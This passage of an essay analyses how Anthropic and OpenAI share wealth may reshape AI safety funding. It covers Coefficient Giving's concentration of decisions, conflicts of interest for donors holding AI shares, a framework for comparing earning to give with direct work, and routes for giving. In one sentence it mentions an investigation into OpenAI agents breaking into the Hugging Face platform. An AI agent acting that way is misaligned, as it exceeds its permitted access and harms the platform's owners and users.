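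The Foundation could change the field far more than that. If it gave away 5 per cent of its stake each year, it would spend $11 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient expects to commit to it in 2026. The field would then have two very large funders, one of which would owe almost all its wealth to a company whose models the field's evaluators test.

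### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy across all causes. Transformer's similar figure of $37.8 billion is the total value of the Anthropic founders' pledges at the company's February valuation of $380 billion.

The Associated Press article on KSL describes the estimate as "napkin math" based on the companies' valuations. Turning a valuation into a yearly amount requires assumptions about how much of the company donors will give away and how fast they will spend the money. A rough calculation shows how much the speed matters. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed confidentially for its listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The founders' and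 staff pledges, with the match, come to about 12 per cent of the company, or about $115 billion at that valuation. With the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion stake, the total is $335 billion. Giving $37 billion a year would mean spending 11 per cent of that annually. At 5 per cent, the usual legal minimum for American private foundations, the yearly amount would be about $17 billion.

Her own inputs may differ, and the total has grown since. With the offer price and the Public Benefit Fund included, a rate of 11 per cent gives about $52 billion. In September, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected roughly $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The two estimates may draw on the same information, so their agreement is weak evidence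 that either is right.

If the new donors gave 5 per cent of their $37 billion to AI safety, they would double the field's philanthropic funding, since its known funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Giving 1 per cent would add $370 million, less than Coefficient gave in 2025. Either is possible, because most of the donors haven't publicly chosen their causes.

Early statements and commitments suggest that the money could go to several causes. The US Treasury Secretary said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes the money will go to extreme poverty, and the head of Wild Animal Initiative, a research funder, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals. Anthropic itself has recently committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places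 people at non-profits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2026 it also gave $40 million, or 9 per cent of the four amounts combined, to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though this was political spending rather than charity.

Anthropic's staff may care more about AI safety than the company's gifts suggest. Dario Amodei and several colleagues have publicly pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. But 30 people are a small part of the staff, and many effective altruists give mainly to global health.

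### More donors, the same advisers

Seven founders with $16 billion each would be seven donors nearly as rich as Moskovitz and Tuna, who in late 2025 had about $11 billion of personal wealth and another $10 billion in Good Ventures. A founder who spent 5 per cent of a $16 billion pledge each year would give $800 million a year. If half of that went to AI safety, it would equal about 40 per cent of Coefficient's AI budget. Even one such funder could take over as the main supporter of Redwood Research or Epoch AI, which Tallinn can't do.

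Whether these donations make funding decisions less concentrated depends on who advises the founders and their staff. An engineer with a demanding job who has just received $25 million for charity is likely to ask for help. Transformer names four organisations well placed to advise on AI safety donations: Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

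Coefficient decides on 54 per cent of the money expected in 2026. New money lowers that share only if less than 54 per cent of it goes where Coefficient recommends, however many donors it comes from. If a thousand engineers all followed Coefficient's list, the field's funding decisions would become more concentrated, although the field would be less exposed to Moskovitz and Tuna changing their minds.

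Coefficient can also advise others to fund groups that it doesn't fund itself, such as a right-of-centre think tank that Good Ventures has declined to fund. Such a group may therefore gain from the new donors even if Coefficient chooses for them, though a group that Coefficient considers weak would not. Berger expects Coefficient to grow but not to be "overwhelmingly dominant", and he says there is plenty of room for other organisations. That seems believable, because no adviser has the staff to serve thousands of new donors. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, who has met only a couple of Anthropic employees, thinks his contacts with their advisers may be more useful.

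The shortage of grantmakers could also leave the money unspent. Kumar Garg, president of the science funder Renaissance Philanthropy, warns that giving away large sums is hard and doesn't happen automatically. An engineer who can't find an adviser she trusts can leave $25 million in a donor-advised fund indefinitely, and she will already have received the tax deduction for her own shares.

### If AI shares fell by 80 per cent

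In 2021, 80,000 Hours warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value. If Anthropic's shares fell that far from the offer price, they would trade at $16.60 and the company would be worth about $300 billion, somewhat below its valuation in February 2026. The $248 billion would shrink to about $50 billion, still more than twice what Moskovitz and Tuna had in late 2025.

The effect of a fall in share prices on AI safety funding depends on when it comes. Suppose Anthropic's staff eventually give away a tenth of their pledged and matched shares each year, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. At the offer price, this would add about $660 million to the $1.85 billion expected from existing funders in 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI shares both fell by 80 per cent before staff could sell, the staff would give about $130 million instead. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million would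 drop to $50 million if it cut its grants in proportion.

Coefficient would lose less. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year and own no part of OpenAI. Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February, so the stake might be worth about $2 billion at the offer price. An 80 per cent fall would cost the couple $1.6 billion, or about 7 per cent of their wealth. The table assumes that Coefficient cuts its AI grants by 7 per cent and that other funders change nothing.

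| How Anthropic's staff choose grants | Coefficient's share of decisions if prices hold | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of Coefficient | 40% | 54% |
| Half on Coefficient's advice | 53% | 58% |
| All on Coefficient's advice | 66% | 62% |

If staff choose independently, the crash would return Coefficient's share of funding to its 2026 level. Total funding would fall by about a third, from $2.5 billion to $1.7 billion, and the field would again depend on Coefficient just as many grantees lost their newer donors.

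The damage could be greater, because an AI crash would probably also hurt Meta, where Moskovitz made most of his fortune. If his $11 billion of personal wealth fell by a third as well, the couple would lose nearly a quarter of their money. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic too, though it is unclear how much of his wealth depends on it. Some of Longview's clients may also hold AI shares. A group that replaced half its Coefficient money with gifts from Anthropic engineers would be safer if Coefficient declined to renew its grant, but not much safer in a crash.

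Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic shares are probably less than a tenth of the wealth behind Coefficient, so Redwood's case is weak evidence of such dependence today. The argument will become stronger if groups like Redwood start to rely on donations from Anthropic's founders and staff.

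The harm from a crash would also depend on its cause. If investors sold because AI progress had stalled, safety work might be less urgent and the loss of funding easier to bear. A serious accident could also lower share prices, and the field would then lose funding just when it needed more.

Donors can protect their giving by selling as soon as they are allowed to. If the engineer transfers her shares in May 2027 and her donor-advised fund sells them that week, a crash in June won't affect her grants. If the AI industry collapsed, charities would lose future grants, but they would be safer than FTX's grantees were. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares.

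### Donors who own part of the industry

Critics worry that money from AI companies will favour safety work that suits those companies. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicts that such donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and suggests that groups such as PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI will get little from the sale of Anthropic shares. In a discussion of Anthropic's safety policy, Karnofsky argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. That may be the most practical approach, but it also costs an Anthropic shareholder the least.

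Even a generous Anthropic founder has a reason to avoid funding strict regulation. An average founder owns about $20 billion of shares and has pledged to donate $16 billion of them. A law that reduced Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent would cost the founder $400 million personally and reduce future donations by $1.6 billion. The loss of donations would give a founder who cared only about malaria a charitable reason to oppose the law.

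The problem is most serious for organisations that review AI companies. Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review it. A reviewer that took $5 million a year from Anthropic engineers would depend on people who own shares in the company, even though it owned none itself. METR avoids this by refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

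The usual reply is that donors make their own decisions, independently of the company. An Anthropic engineer doesn't need her manager's approval to support a critic of the company, and once her donor-advised fund has sold its shares, a stricter law can't reduce the money left in it. Some employees also held their views before they had any shares. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, its co-founder Ben Mann wrote about why he considered himself an effective altruist.

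The behaviour of earlier investors gives the reply some support. Tallinn wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, although he owns part of Anthropic. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, though MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Someone protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to support MIRI, so Moskovitz's gift makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. However, both men are investors, and neither has colleagues at Anthropic who might resent his grants.

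The reply works better for ordinary staff than for founders, who are donors but also control the business. The founders jointly own a company whose special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The reply doesn't apply to the Public Benefit Fund at all, because the company owns it.

Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic employees receive special shares for voting on certain limited matters, and that these votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares employees have pledged to charity. By his reading, the employees and founders together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the company's directors. A pledge therefore gives an employee some influence over Anthropic as well as money to donate. She might use that influence to make the company more cautious, but a reviewer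 who accepted her money could not treat her as independent of it.

Donors can reduce the conflict by letting someone else choose the recipients. A founder could give $100 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and let recommenders with no stake in any AI company decide who gets the grants. PauseAI would then have to convince one of those recommenders, instead of someone whose fortune depends on Anthropic's growth.

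## Earning to give compared with direct work

A person who can fill a post that an AI safety organisation would otherwise leave empty will usually do more good by taking it than by earning to give. Someone who is only slightly better than another good applicant will often do more good by donating, if the money goes to underfunded work. Most published estimates of a hire's value are opinions, and some date from years when the field's finances were very different. Grantmaking at a very large funder is the clearest case for direct work, because even under cautious assumptions a good grantmaker is worth more than most people could donate from a salary.

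### Money and work in one unit

A donation and a job are easier to compare in a single unit. The unit here is the value of the last dollar that Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, spends on AI safety. D is the extra amount a person could donate each year by taking the better-paid job, and k is the value of each of those dollars. A gift that only displaces Coefficient's money has a k of 1. If a dollar is worth 4 to the grantee but half of the gift displaces Coefficient's money, k is 2.5.

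The value of her work, W, depends on what would happen if she turned the job down. Suppose a think tank makes her an offer. Her work there would be worth w a year, and the next-best applicant's would be worth w₀. The think tank pays the salary whichever of them it hires, so she adds only the difference:

W = w − w₀

If nobody else would take the post, the think tank would keep the salary, s, and could spend it on something else. She then adds

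W = w − s

Earning to give does more good if

D·k > W

Suppose she would donate D = $100,000 and her direct work is worth W = $300,000. At k = 1 the donation is worth $100,000, so direct work is better, while at k = 4 it is worth $400,000, so earning to give is better. The break-even k is 3, which is within the range of two to five that Coefficient claims for donors who take its advice. At k = 2, the more believable end of that range, the donation is worth $200,000, so she should take the direct-work job.

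She can get a rough idea of W by asking organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests that someone who could donate $30,000 a year ask them whether they would prefer the money or the person. *Should you switch away from earning to give* recommends asking how large a donation they would value as much as the person, and says that the conversation can be awkward.

The organisation will answer in its own dollars, which may be worth more than Coefficient's. If the think tank would give up $300,000 of donations to hire her, and each of its dollars is worth 4 of Coefficient's, then W is $1.2 million and her $100,000 donation is still worth less than her work. If she would donate to the same organisation that wants to hire her, k affects both sides equally, so she can compare her donation directly with its answer. A high k favours earning only if she can give to a group that needs money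 more than the one that wants to hire her.

80,000 Hours, for example, needs people more than money. Todd, its co-founder, told the SuperDataScience podcast that the organisation was fully funded and that listeners should not donate to it, but it was advertising many jobs in May 2026.

### An engineer and a head of operations

80,000 Hours illustrates earning to give with Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google. In its example, he earns $250,000 and donates half, which would pay nearly two non-profit chief executives at $65,000 each. Those salaries are years out of date, but $125,000 is still a realistic donation for a well-paid engineer.

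Suppose another engineer could donate that much or take a junior research post. Her research would be worth $250,000 a year and the runner-up's $220,000, so W is $30,000. She should keep her job and donate, even if k is only 1.

The answer changes if the runner-up would find other useful work in the field. If that work were worth $100,000 a year more than it cost, the engineer would add $130,000 by taking the post and freeing the runner-up to do it, which is slightly more than her donation at k = 1. But junior posts attract many good applicants, and a runner-up who can't find another post may leave the field.

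A head of operations is a different case. Suppose an AI safety group can't manage any more staff until it finds one, so it can't hire five researchers whose work would each be worth $140,000 a year more than it costs. A good candidate would add $700,000 a year, less her $200,000 salary, so W is $500,000. If she could otherwise donate $150,000 a year from a business job, earning to give would be better only if k exceeded 3.3.

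This advantage lasts in full only while the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the group would have found someone else after a year, whose work was worth $150,000 a year less than hers, then W averages about $267,000 a year over three years, and the break-even k falls to 1.8. A candidate should therefore ask how long the group has been looking, as well as how much it needs someone.

### A possible grantmaker

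A new grantmaker at Coefficient can't count as her own contribution all of the $30 million or more that Muehlhauser expects her to direct in the first year. The money would otherwise usually wait about a year and then go to other grants, so she adds only the benefit of spending it sooner and of choosing better. Let M be the amount, δ the fraction of its value that a year's delay would destroy, and g the fraction she adds by making better choices. Then

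W = M(δ + g) − s

Coefficient Giving advertised grantmaker jobs at $151,800 to $189,000 a year. The table uses $170,000 for s and $30 million for M.

| Value lost through a year's delay | W if her choices are no better | W if her choices are 5% better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$0.17 million | $1.33 million |
| 1% | $0.13 million | $1.63 million |
| 5% | $1.33 million | $2.83 million |
| 20% | $5.83 million | $7.33 million |

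If a year's delay reduces the value by 5 per cent, an engineer who donates $125,000 would need a k of nearly 11 to match the grantmaker, even if the grantmaker's choices were only average. But if the grantmaker's choices were 5 per cent worse, that would cancel the whole benefit of spending sooner.

The $30 million is a recruiter's estimate, and Coefficient's 2025 grantmaking suggests a lower figure. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a member of its staff, reports that a team of 11 gave away over $150 million that year, or about $14 million per person. At $14 million and a 5 per cent loss from delay, W is still about $530,000. Coefficient has more than doubled its AI budget since then, so $30 million is plausible for 2026.

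An average per person can exaggerate what one more person adds, since the existing staff might have made most of the same grants. There is some evidence that they wouldn't have. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that his team tripled in a year, roughly tripled its grants and kept its impact per dollar about the same. But the team judged its own impact per dollar, and a larger budget may partly explain the growth.

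Catherine Brewer of Coefficient gave 80,000 Hours an example of what fast grantmaking can achieve. Two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab used a Coefficient grant to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly, so nearly all its value depended on speed.

A good grantmaker may also improve the choice of grants. A critic quoted in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* says that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lack a detailed understanding of the hardest technical problems in alignment. If that is true, a researcher with that understanding could raise g by several percentage points. However, the critic favours particular kinds of research, and other experts might not consider her choices better.

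Junior grantmakers at other funders direct smaller sums, which 80,000 Hours expects to be a few million dollars a year. If one of them directs $3 million and prevents a 5 per cent loss from delay, the benefit is $150,000, which is less than her salary. She would then have to choose much better grants than her colleagues to do more good than a well-paid donor.

Grantmaking is hard to enter, and advisers disagree about how much experience it requires. 80,000 Hours recommends knowing AI safety well, ideally having worked in the field, and being a good judge of people. Investors, managers and recruiters may already have that last skill from their work. Muehlhauser says Coefficient's generalist roles often suit people straight out of university. But when he named four colleagues hired early in their careers, a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

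In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving was looking for at least ten grantmakers and generalists for its work on AI and biological risks, and it extended the deadline because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser writes that when a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient often ends up with one fewer grantmaker. This supports using the formula for an empty post, but only for people Coefficient would hire, and most applicants can't know in advance whether they would get an offer.

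The job also has drawbacks that the formula omits. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about the stress of refusing people whose careers depended on them, and about applicants who flattered them. Some regretted grants that had done harm, such as funding for advocacy that caused a political backlash. Their experience may be of little use outside AI safety, and a funder can overrule their choices. An experienced researcher would also have to give up her research, so she should compare grantmaking with her research as well as with donating.

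### What employers say a hire is worth

In an early informal survey by 80,000 Hours at a conference for effective altruists, organisations said they were, on average, only slightly shorter of people than of money. The survey covered the whole movement, and AI safety was then a small part of it.

Todd gave far higher values in his 2021 article about the funding overhang. He thought a donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be as valuable as one more good person in a leadership role. Elsewhere in the article he gave a range of $400,000 to $4 million. He presented these figures as his own preferences and stressed that they varied greatly with the person's fit for the job.

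Todd's figures also depended on the funding overhang, so they are a poor guide to 2023, when money was scarce. If the marginal dollar does twice as much good as it did in 2021, the same person's work is worth half as many dollars. The figures may be closer to the truth in 2026 for roles that large budgets have made more valuable, such as grantmaking.

Calculating W from the size of the risk is no more reliable. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* used a 0.75 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, which it attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's actual 2022 estimate was 25 per cent, 33 times as high. The article's author has since acknowledged the error and now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

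W may even be negative. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that one person's work on AI is only slightly more likely to help than to do harm. A researcher might do excellent work but turn an important official against AI safety. A donor who pays that researcher's salary takes the same risk, so this uncertainty doesn't favour earning to give.

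### Which skills are scarce

There is more recent evidence about which posts are hard to fill than about the value of filling them. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek summarised the documents on hiring that she could find from roughly the previous three years. The table pairs her findings with their likely consequences for someone choosing a career.

| Role | Evidence | How strong it is | Likely W |
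|---|---|---|---|
| Junior technical researcher | Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants; 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026 | Her own unpublished counts | Low unless the candidate is exceptional |
| Senior researcher or research manager | Employers lack people who can supervise juniors | Interviews with hiring managers | High |
| AI security specialist | Nearly half of AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board require security skills | Count of advertisements | Probably high |
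| Policy specialist | Employers want people who combine technical and political knowledge | Mostly a 2023 survey and unpublished data | Uncertain |
| Senior operations manager | Vacancies can prevent an organisation from growing | Five interviews and anecdotes | High |
| Grantmaker | 30 to 60 people worldwide | A grantmaker's estimate | Very high at Coefficient |
| Founder or chief executive | Some long searches | Anecdotes | Unknown |

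Zurek had worked in AI safety for only four months and warns that her sources came from few organisations, especially Coefficient and MATS. Coefficient is trying to recruit and MATS trains recruits, so both have reasons to emphasise shortages. However, neither gains much from publicising the low acceptance rates, which are evidence against a general shortage of junior researchers.

Employers can also be short of good candidates while having too many applicants. Generalist openings often attract hundreds of applications, and employers consider almost none of them suitable. Scott Alexander says he has stopped urging friends to apply for such jobs, because organisations plead for staff and then reject thousands of capable people. A particular applicant can therefore infer little about her own W from an announcement that a role is hard to fill.

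A 3 per cent acceptance rate is less discouraging than it looks, because people can apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of five fellowships has a 14 per cent chance of at least one offer. Staff also make mistakes, since they receive thousands of applications and can spend little time on each. But similar programmes are unlikely to decide independently, and a fellowship is only a step towards a job. MATS says 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, so other programmes may do worse.

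In Qureshi (2026), *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Todd says the field still needs technical researchers but is also very short of other staff. He says many organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours named operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring, as their main shortage. He also lists communications and government policy. An accountant who assumes she can help only by donating may therefore have a high W, although Zurek notes that large organisations can usually hire finance staff from outside the field.

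A need for money can be hard to separate from a need for people. In the same interview, Todd recommends donating to METR, which has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. Even at two a quarter, finishing them would take nearly four years. Donations can shorten that only if METR finds people to hire, so the backlog is a reason for capable researchers to apply as well as for others to give.

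### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours helped make earning to give famous but soon began to recommend it less. Its *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that the effective altruism movement had overlooked causes that needed people more than money, and that this imbalance would probably last. It made an exception for anyone who thought the best cause was direct cash transfers to very poor people, which can absorb enormous sums. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give* reports that, at around the same time, 80,000 Hours thought earning to give was the best choice for only a small proportion of effective altruists.

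In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people work on the risks of advanced AI. That April, Todd published *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?*. By May 2026, he was listing donations first among the ways to help without changing careers, but most of his advice was about how to change them.

The charity's main page on earning to give says the approach is not usually the best way to have an impact but is worth considering. Earning to give suits people who would excel in a well-paid job, don't want to leave one they already have, or can't find direct work that fits them. It also suits people who are unsure which problem matters most, because donors can change causes more easily than most employees can. The page recommends using the donation as a baseline for comparison, since people can estimate what they would give more easily than what their work would achieve.

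This advice is not specific to AI safety, and some of it is old. The page still describes Sam Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, although a jury convicted him in November 2023. Its general preference for direct work therefore may not apply to AI safety in 2026, when budgets are larger.

Rob Wiblin, who interviews guests for the charity's podcast, gives a more specific rule. He guesses that direct work beats earning to give for most people who can get a job at an AI company or at an organisation that badly wants them, and that everyone else should seriously consider donating. He says he hasn't thought about it deeply. But the rule fits the formula, because an organisation that badly wants someone probably has no close substitute.

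80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient, which needs grantmakers more than it needs small donors. 80,000 Hours also measures its success partly by the people it helps into new jobs. Both could make it too optimistic about direct work. But its advice was already shifting toward direct work in 2015, when far less money was available.

### Why earning may still be better

Most people who want to work in AI safety will not be offered one of the few senior posts. A rejected applicant's W is zero, however valuable the job would have been, and an accepted applicant may only displace someone almost as good. A gift of $50,000 has some effect even if the donor has no talent for research. The blogger Celeste has proposed earning to give as roughly the default for effective altruists who are neither geniuses nor saints, according to Nottingham's critical reply, *a rapid response to celeste re e2g*.

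Money can also do things that an extra employee can't. A donor can fund a lobbying group one year and a research lab the next, and people whose skills the field doesn't need can pay for the skills it does. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour but volunteers to do minimum-wage work for a charity. If she worked another hour and donated the pay, the charity could hire many people to do the same task.

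Karnofsky thinks the case for donating to AI safety is getting stronger. The field has more useful work to fund, and it is becoming awkward for one or a few large funders to pay for everything. His ties to Coefficient and Anthropic are one reason some groups may prefer an independent donor's money.

But he also thinks that opportunities for direct work are better than ever, so the balance between earning to give and direct work may not have changed. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* argues that modest gifts are a significant way to help, but accepts that most people who could do very valuable direct work should do it, even if they could earn a fortune.

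Earning to give is strongest as a choice for people who have looked for direct work and found that they would add little. Someone who can apply in the evenings and keep donating risks only her time by looking. If she has a 14 per cent chance of getting a post in which she would do $200,000 more good a year than her donations do, applying is worth an expected $28,000 a year.

### Taking an AI company job in order to donate

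AI companies pay well, and some jobs there come with shares that could become very valuable. Anthropic also matches some employees' donations of shares. A person who wants to earn to give might therefore expect to donate more from an AI company than from anywhere else. The comparison has to include any harm the job does, H, and the limits on where the money can go:

D(1 + m)·k − H

Here m is the number of dollars the employer adds to each dollar donated. Suppose an engineer working at a bank could donate $100,000 a year to METR. If she thinks each dollar given to METR is worth $3, her donations are worth $300,000 a year. At an AI company she could donate $150,000 a year, and a one-to-one match (m = 1) would bring the total to $300,000. But METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, and she thinks a dollar given to her next choice is worth only $1.50. Her donations would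 then be worth $450,000 a year, so the AI company is better only if H is less than $150,000 a year.

Nobody knows H precisely. An engineer who makes models more capable may bring dangerous systems closer, but the company would probably have hired someone else, so H includes only the harm she adds beyond what that person would have done. To be consistent, she would also have to reduce W for safety jobs, counting only the good she does beyond what another hire would have done.

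People who think one company is safer than its rivals may consider H negative. Karnofsky argues that helping a good AI company succeed can be valuable even in an ordinary job, such as on its legal team, and that some of these jobs also suit earning to give. He works for one of those companies and acknowledges that the point is debatable. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* also calls earning to give a fine reason to work at an AI company, but says there are further reasons against it.

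80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job in order to donate, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm. It cites Bankman-Fried, whose fraud hurt FTX's customers and damaged the causes he supported. An engineer who believes her work makes a catastrophe more likely should follow that advice, since she could easily underestimate H when a low estimate lets her keep a large salary.

Employees who hold shares can also lose money by speaking out. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* writes that OpenAI threatened in its contracts to take away departing staff's equity if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left over safety concerns, was prepared to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms in 2024 after they became public. Even without such a clause, an employee who hopes to donate $2 million of shares has a reason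 to stay silent until she can sell them.

Those shares also expose her donations to the same crash that could put her out of work. A salary from a hospital or an insurance company is less likely to disappear when other donors lose their AI wealth, so it may fund more work when the field most needs help.

### Short timelines and long careers

Nottingham objects to earning to give mainly because AI may soon replace the job that funds the donations. A London technology worker might have only two to six years of donations left, worth less than $100,000 to $300,000 in total, just as Anthropic's staff gain billions to give away. Nottingham would prefer her to prepare for that period, for example by learning to manage people, or to create jobs that others can fill.

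The argument is partly right. New money could reduce k, which makes a donation in 2026 more valuable than a promise to give in 2030. But a short career also reduces the total value of direct work, since AI may replace researchers too. Short timelines favour whichever option a person can start first. If the job market lasts T more years and she needs τ years of unpaid training before direct work, that work is better only if

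W(T − τ) > D·k·T

Suppose her donations would be worth $200,000 a year and retraining would take a year. W must then exceed about $222,000 with ten years left, or $300,000 with three. Todd thinks many people can move into AI work within months. If she needed only three months, the three-year figure would fall to about $218,000.

Nobody knows how long well-paid jobs will last. Todd considers scenarios from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. In *The skills AI will make more valuable* (2025), he expects AI to raise average wages at first by making the skills it can't replace more valuable, though wages may fall later. Radiologists in the United States, for example, still earn about $500,000 a year, partly because analysing images takes up only about a third of their time. A donor in such a job could have more to give for several years, but one whose whole job AI can do may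 have much less.

Donors can also lose interest. 80,000 Hours says it used to worry about this a great deal but has since seen many people stick to their plans. It recommends making a public pledge and having friends who also give. Its impression may be too favourable, because people who stop donating are less likely to stay in touch with it.

Even a small yearly risk of stopping can greatly reduce how much a donor should expect to give. Suppose someone plans to donate $100,000 a year for ten years, and each year has a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing the well-paid job. Her expected total is about $650,000 instead of $1 million. If she also has a separate 10 per cent chance each year of permanently losing interest in giving, the total falls to about $460,000. People leave direct work too, so she should make the same adjustment to W.

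Starting with a well-paid job does not rule out direct work later. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, and he and his wife now expect to do more good through their work than through their smaller donations. Business experience may help, since AI safety organisations are short of senior managers.

The change can still be difficult. Zurek reports that moving from business into a senior operations post in AI safety can take enormous effort, because employers want people who already know the field. A donor who needs a Google salary to pay the mortgage would struggle to accept half the pay. An engineer who may want to switch can keep her living costs low and do some part-time work in the field, which would also help her judge where to donate.

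## Giving directly, through a fund, or later

A donor with $5,000 and no contacts in AI safety will usually do more good through a pooled fund than by spending a week choosing a charity. A week of research is easier to justify for a $250,000 gift. Donors should give directly if they know of a good project that the funds have missed. Most should also give soon, because a dollar will probably achieve less once AI company staff can sell their shares, and ordinary investments are unlikely to grow fast enough to make up the difference.

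### Six routes

| Route | Who chooses the recipient | Main cost | Speed | Whose judgement it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to one organisation | The donor | The donor's research time | Days | The donor's, unless copied from a list |
| Pooled fund | The fund's staff | Overhead and loss of control | Days to months | The fund's |
| Regranting | Someone the donor or a platform trusts | Time spent finding that person | Days | The regrantor's |
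| Donor lottery | One donor, drawn at random | The winner's research time | Months | The winner's |
| Advised gift | The donor, with an adviser's help | Meetings and any fees | Weeks to months | Mostly the adviser's |
| Saving | The donor, later | Whatever the delay destroys | A year or more | None yet |

Lists of recommended funds go out of date quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, once the obvious choice for small donors, closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had other valuable things to do. They kept control of three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, and planned to give most of it through Lightcone Commons. The other quarter went to a successor fund with a new team, so some donors' money went to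 people they had not chosen.

EA Funds runs that successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts gifts of any size. It started with about $1 million. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The new team promised quick answers without saying how quick, and warned of delays in the first few months. It planned to publish a report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge it by its reports. Giving What We Can's donation platform has not yet evaluated the fund, according to its page *Effective Altruism Funds*.

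Small donors can also use Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was raising money for its 2026 grants at the start of the year. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. Longview's staff choose the recipients and can act within days. They keep many riskier or confidential projects for private funds offered to people giving over $100,000.

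Parikh and EA Funds also have different ideas about who would best judge grants for the funds they describe. Parikh preferred part-time grantmakers who spend most of their week running organisations or doing research, because full-time grantmakers can lose touch with that work. EA Funds has hired a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis, and it expects a dedicated team to answer applicants faster. Parikh's approach seems better for judging unusual research, but EA Funds' approach seems better for processing many small applications.

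A fund's host can restrict its managers too. Parikh says some of the grants he liked best created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed his fund, and he began to weigh those risks when deciding which grants to consider. EA Funds and the Centre are working on ways to make such grants easier.

On Manifund, a donor can give a budget to a regrantor, who makes grants independently and publishes the reasons. *Regranting in 2026* argues that it is easier to give successful regrantors larger budgets than to expand a foundation's staff. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund hoped to raise $2 million, enough to give 40 people $50,000 each to regrant. One person on its wish list, Joel Becker, works at Anthropic. METR refuses donations directed by Anthropic employees, so Becker could not grant it money from his budget, even if the original donor worked at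 a bank.

Donors who expect to give at least $50,000 in a round can join *Lightcone Commons*. It charges a 5 per cent fee on top of the grants, so a donor with $250,000 could fund about $238,000 in grants. The evaluators include Nate Soares of MIRI and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, so a donor can follow someone who disagrees with Coefficient. But both work for organisations that seek donations, and the donor should allow for a possible conflict of interest.

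Coefficient advises people giving at least $250,000 a year, and its staff know far more about groups' finances than a newcomer could learn alone. A donor who follows its recommendations exactly may fill a funding gap that Good Ventures can't, but won't correct Coefficient's mistakes.

### When research pays

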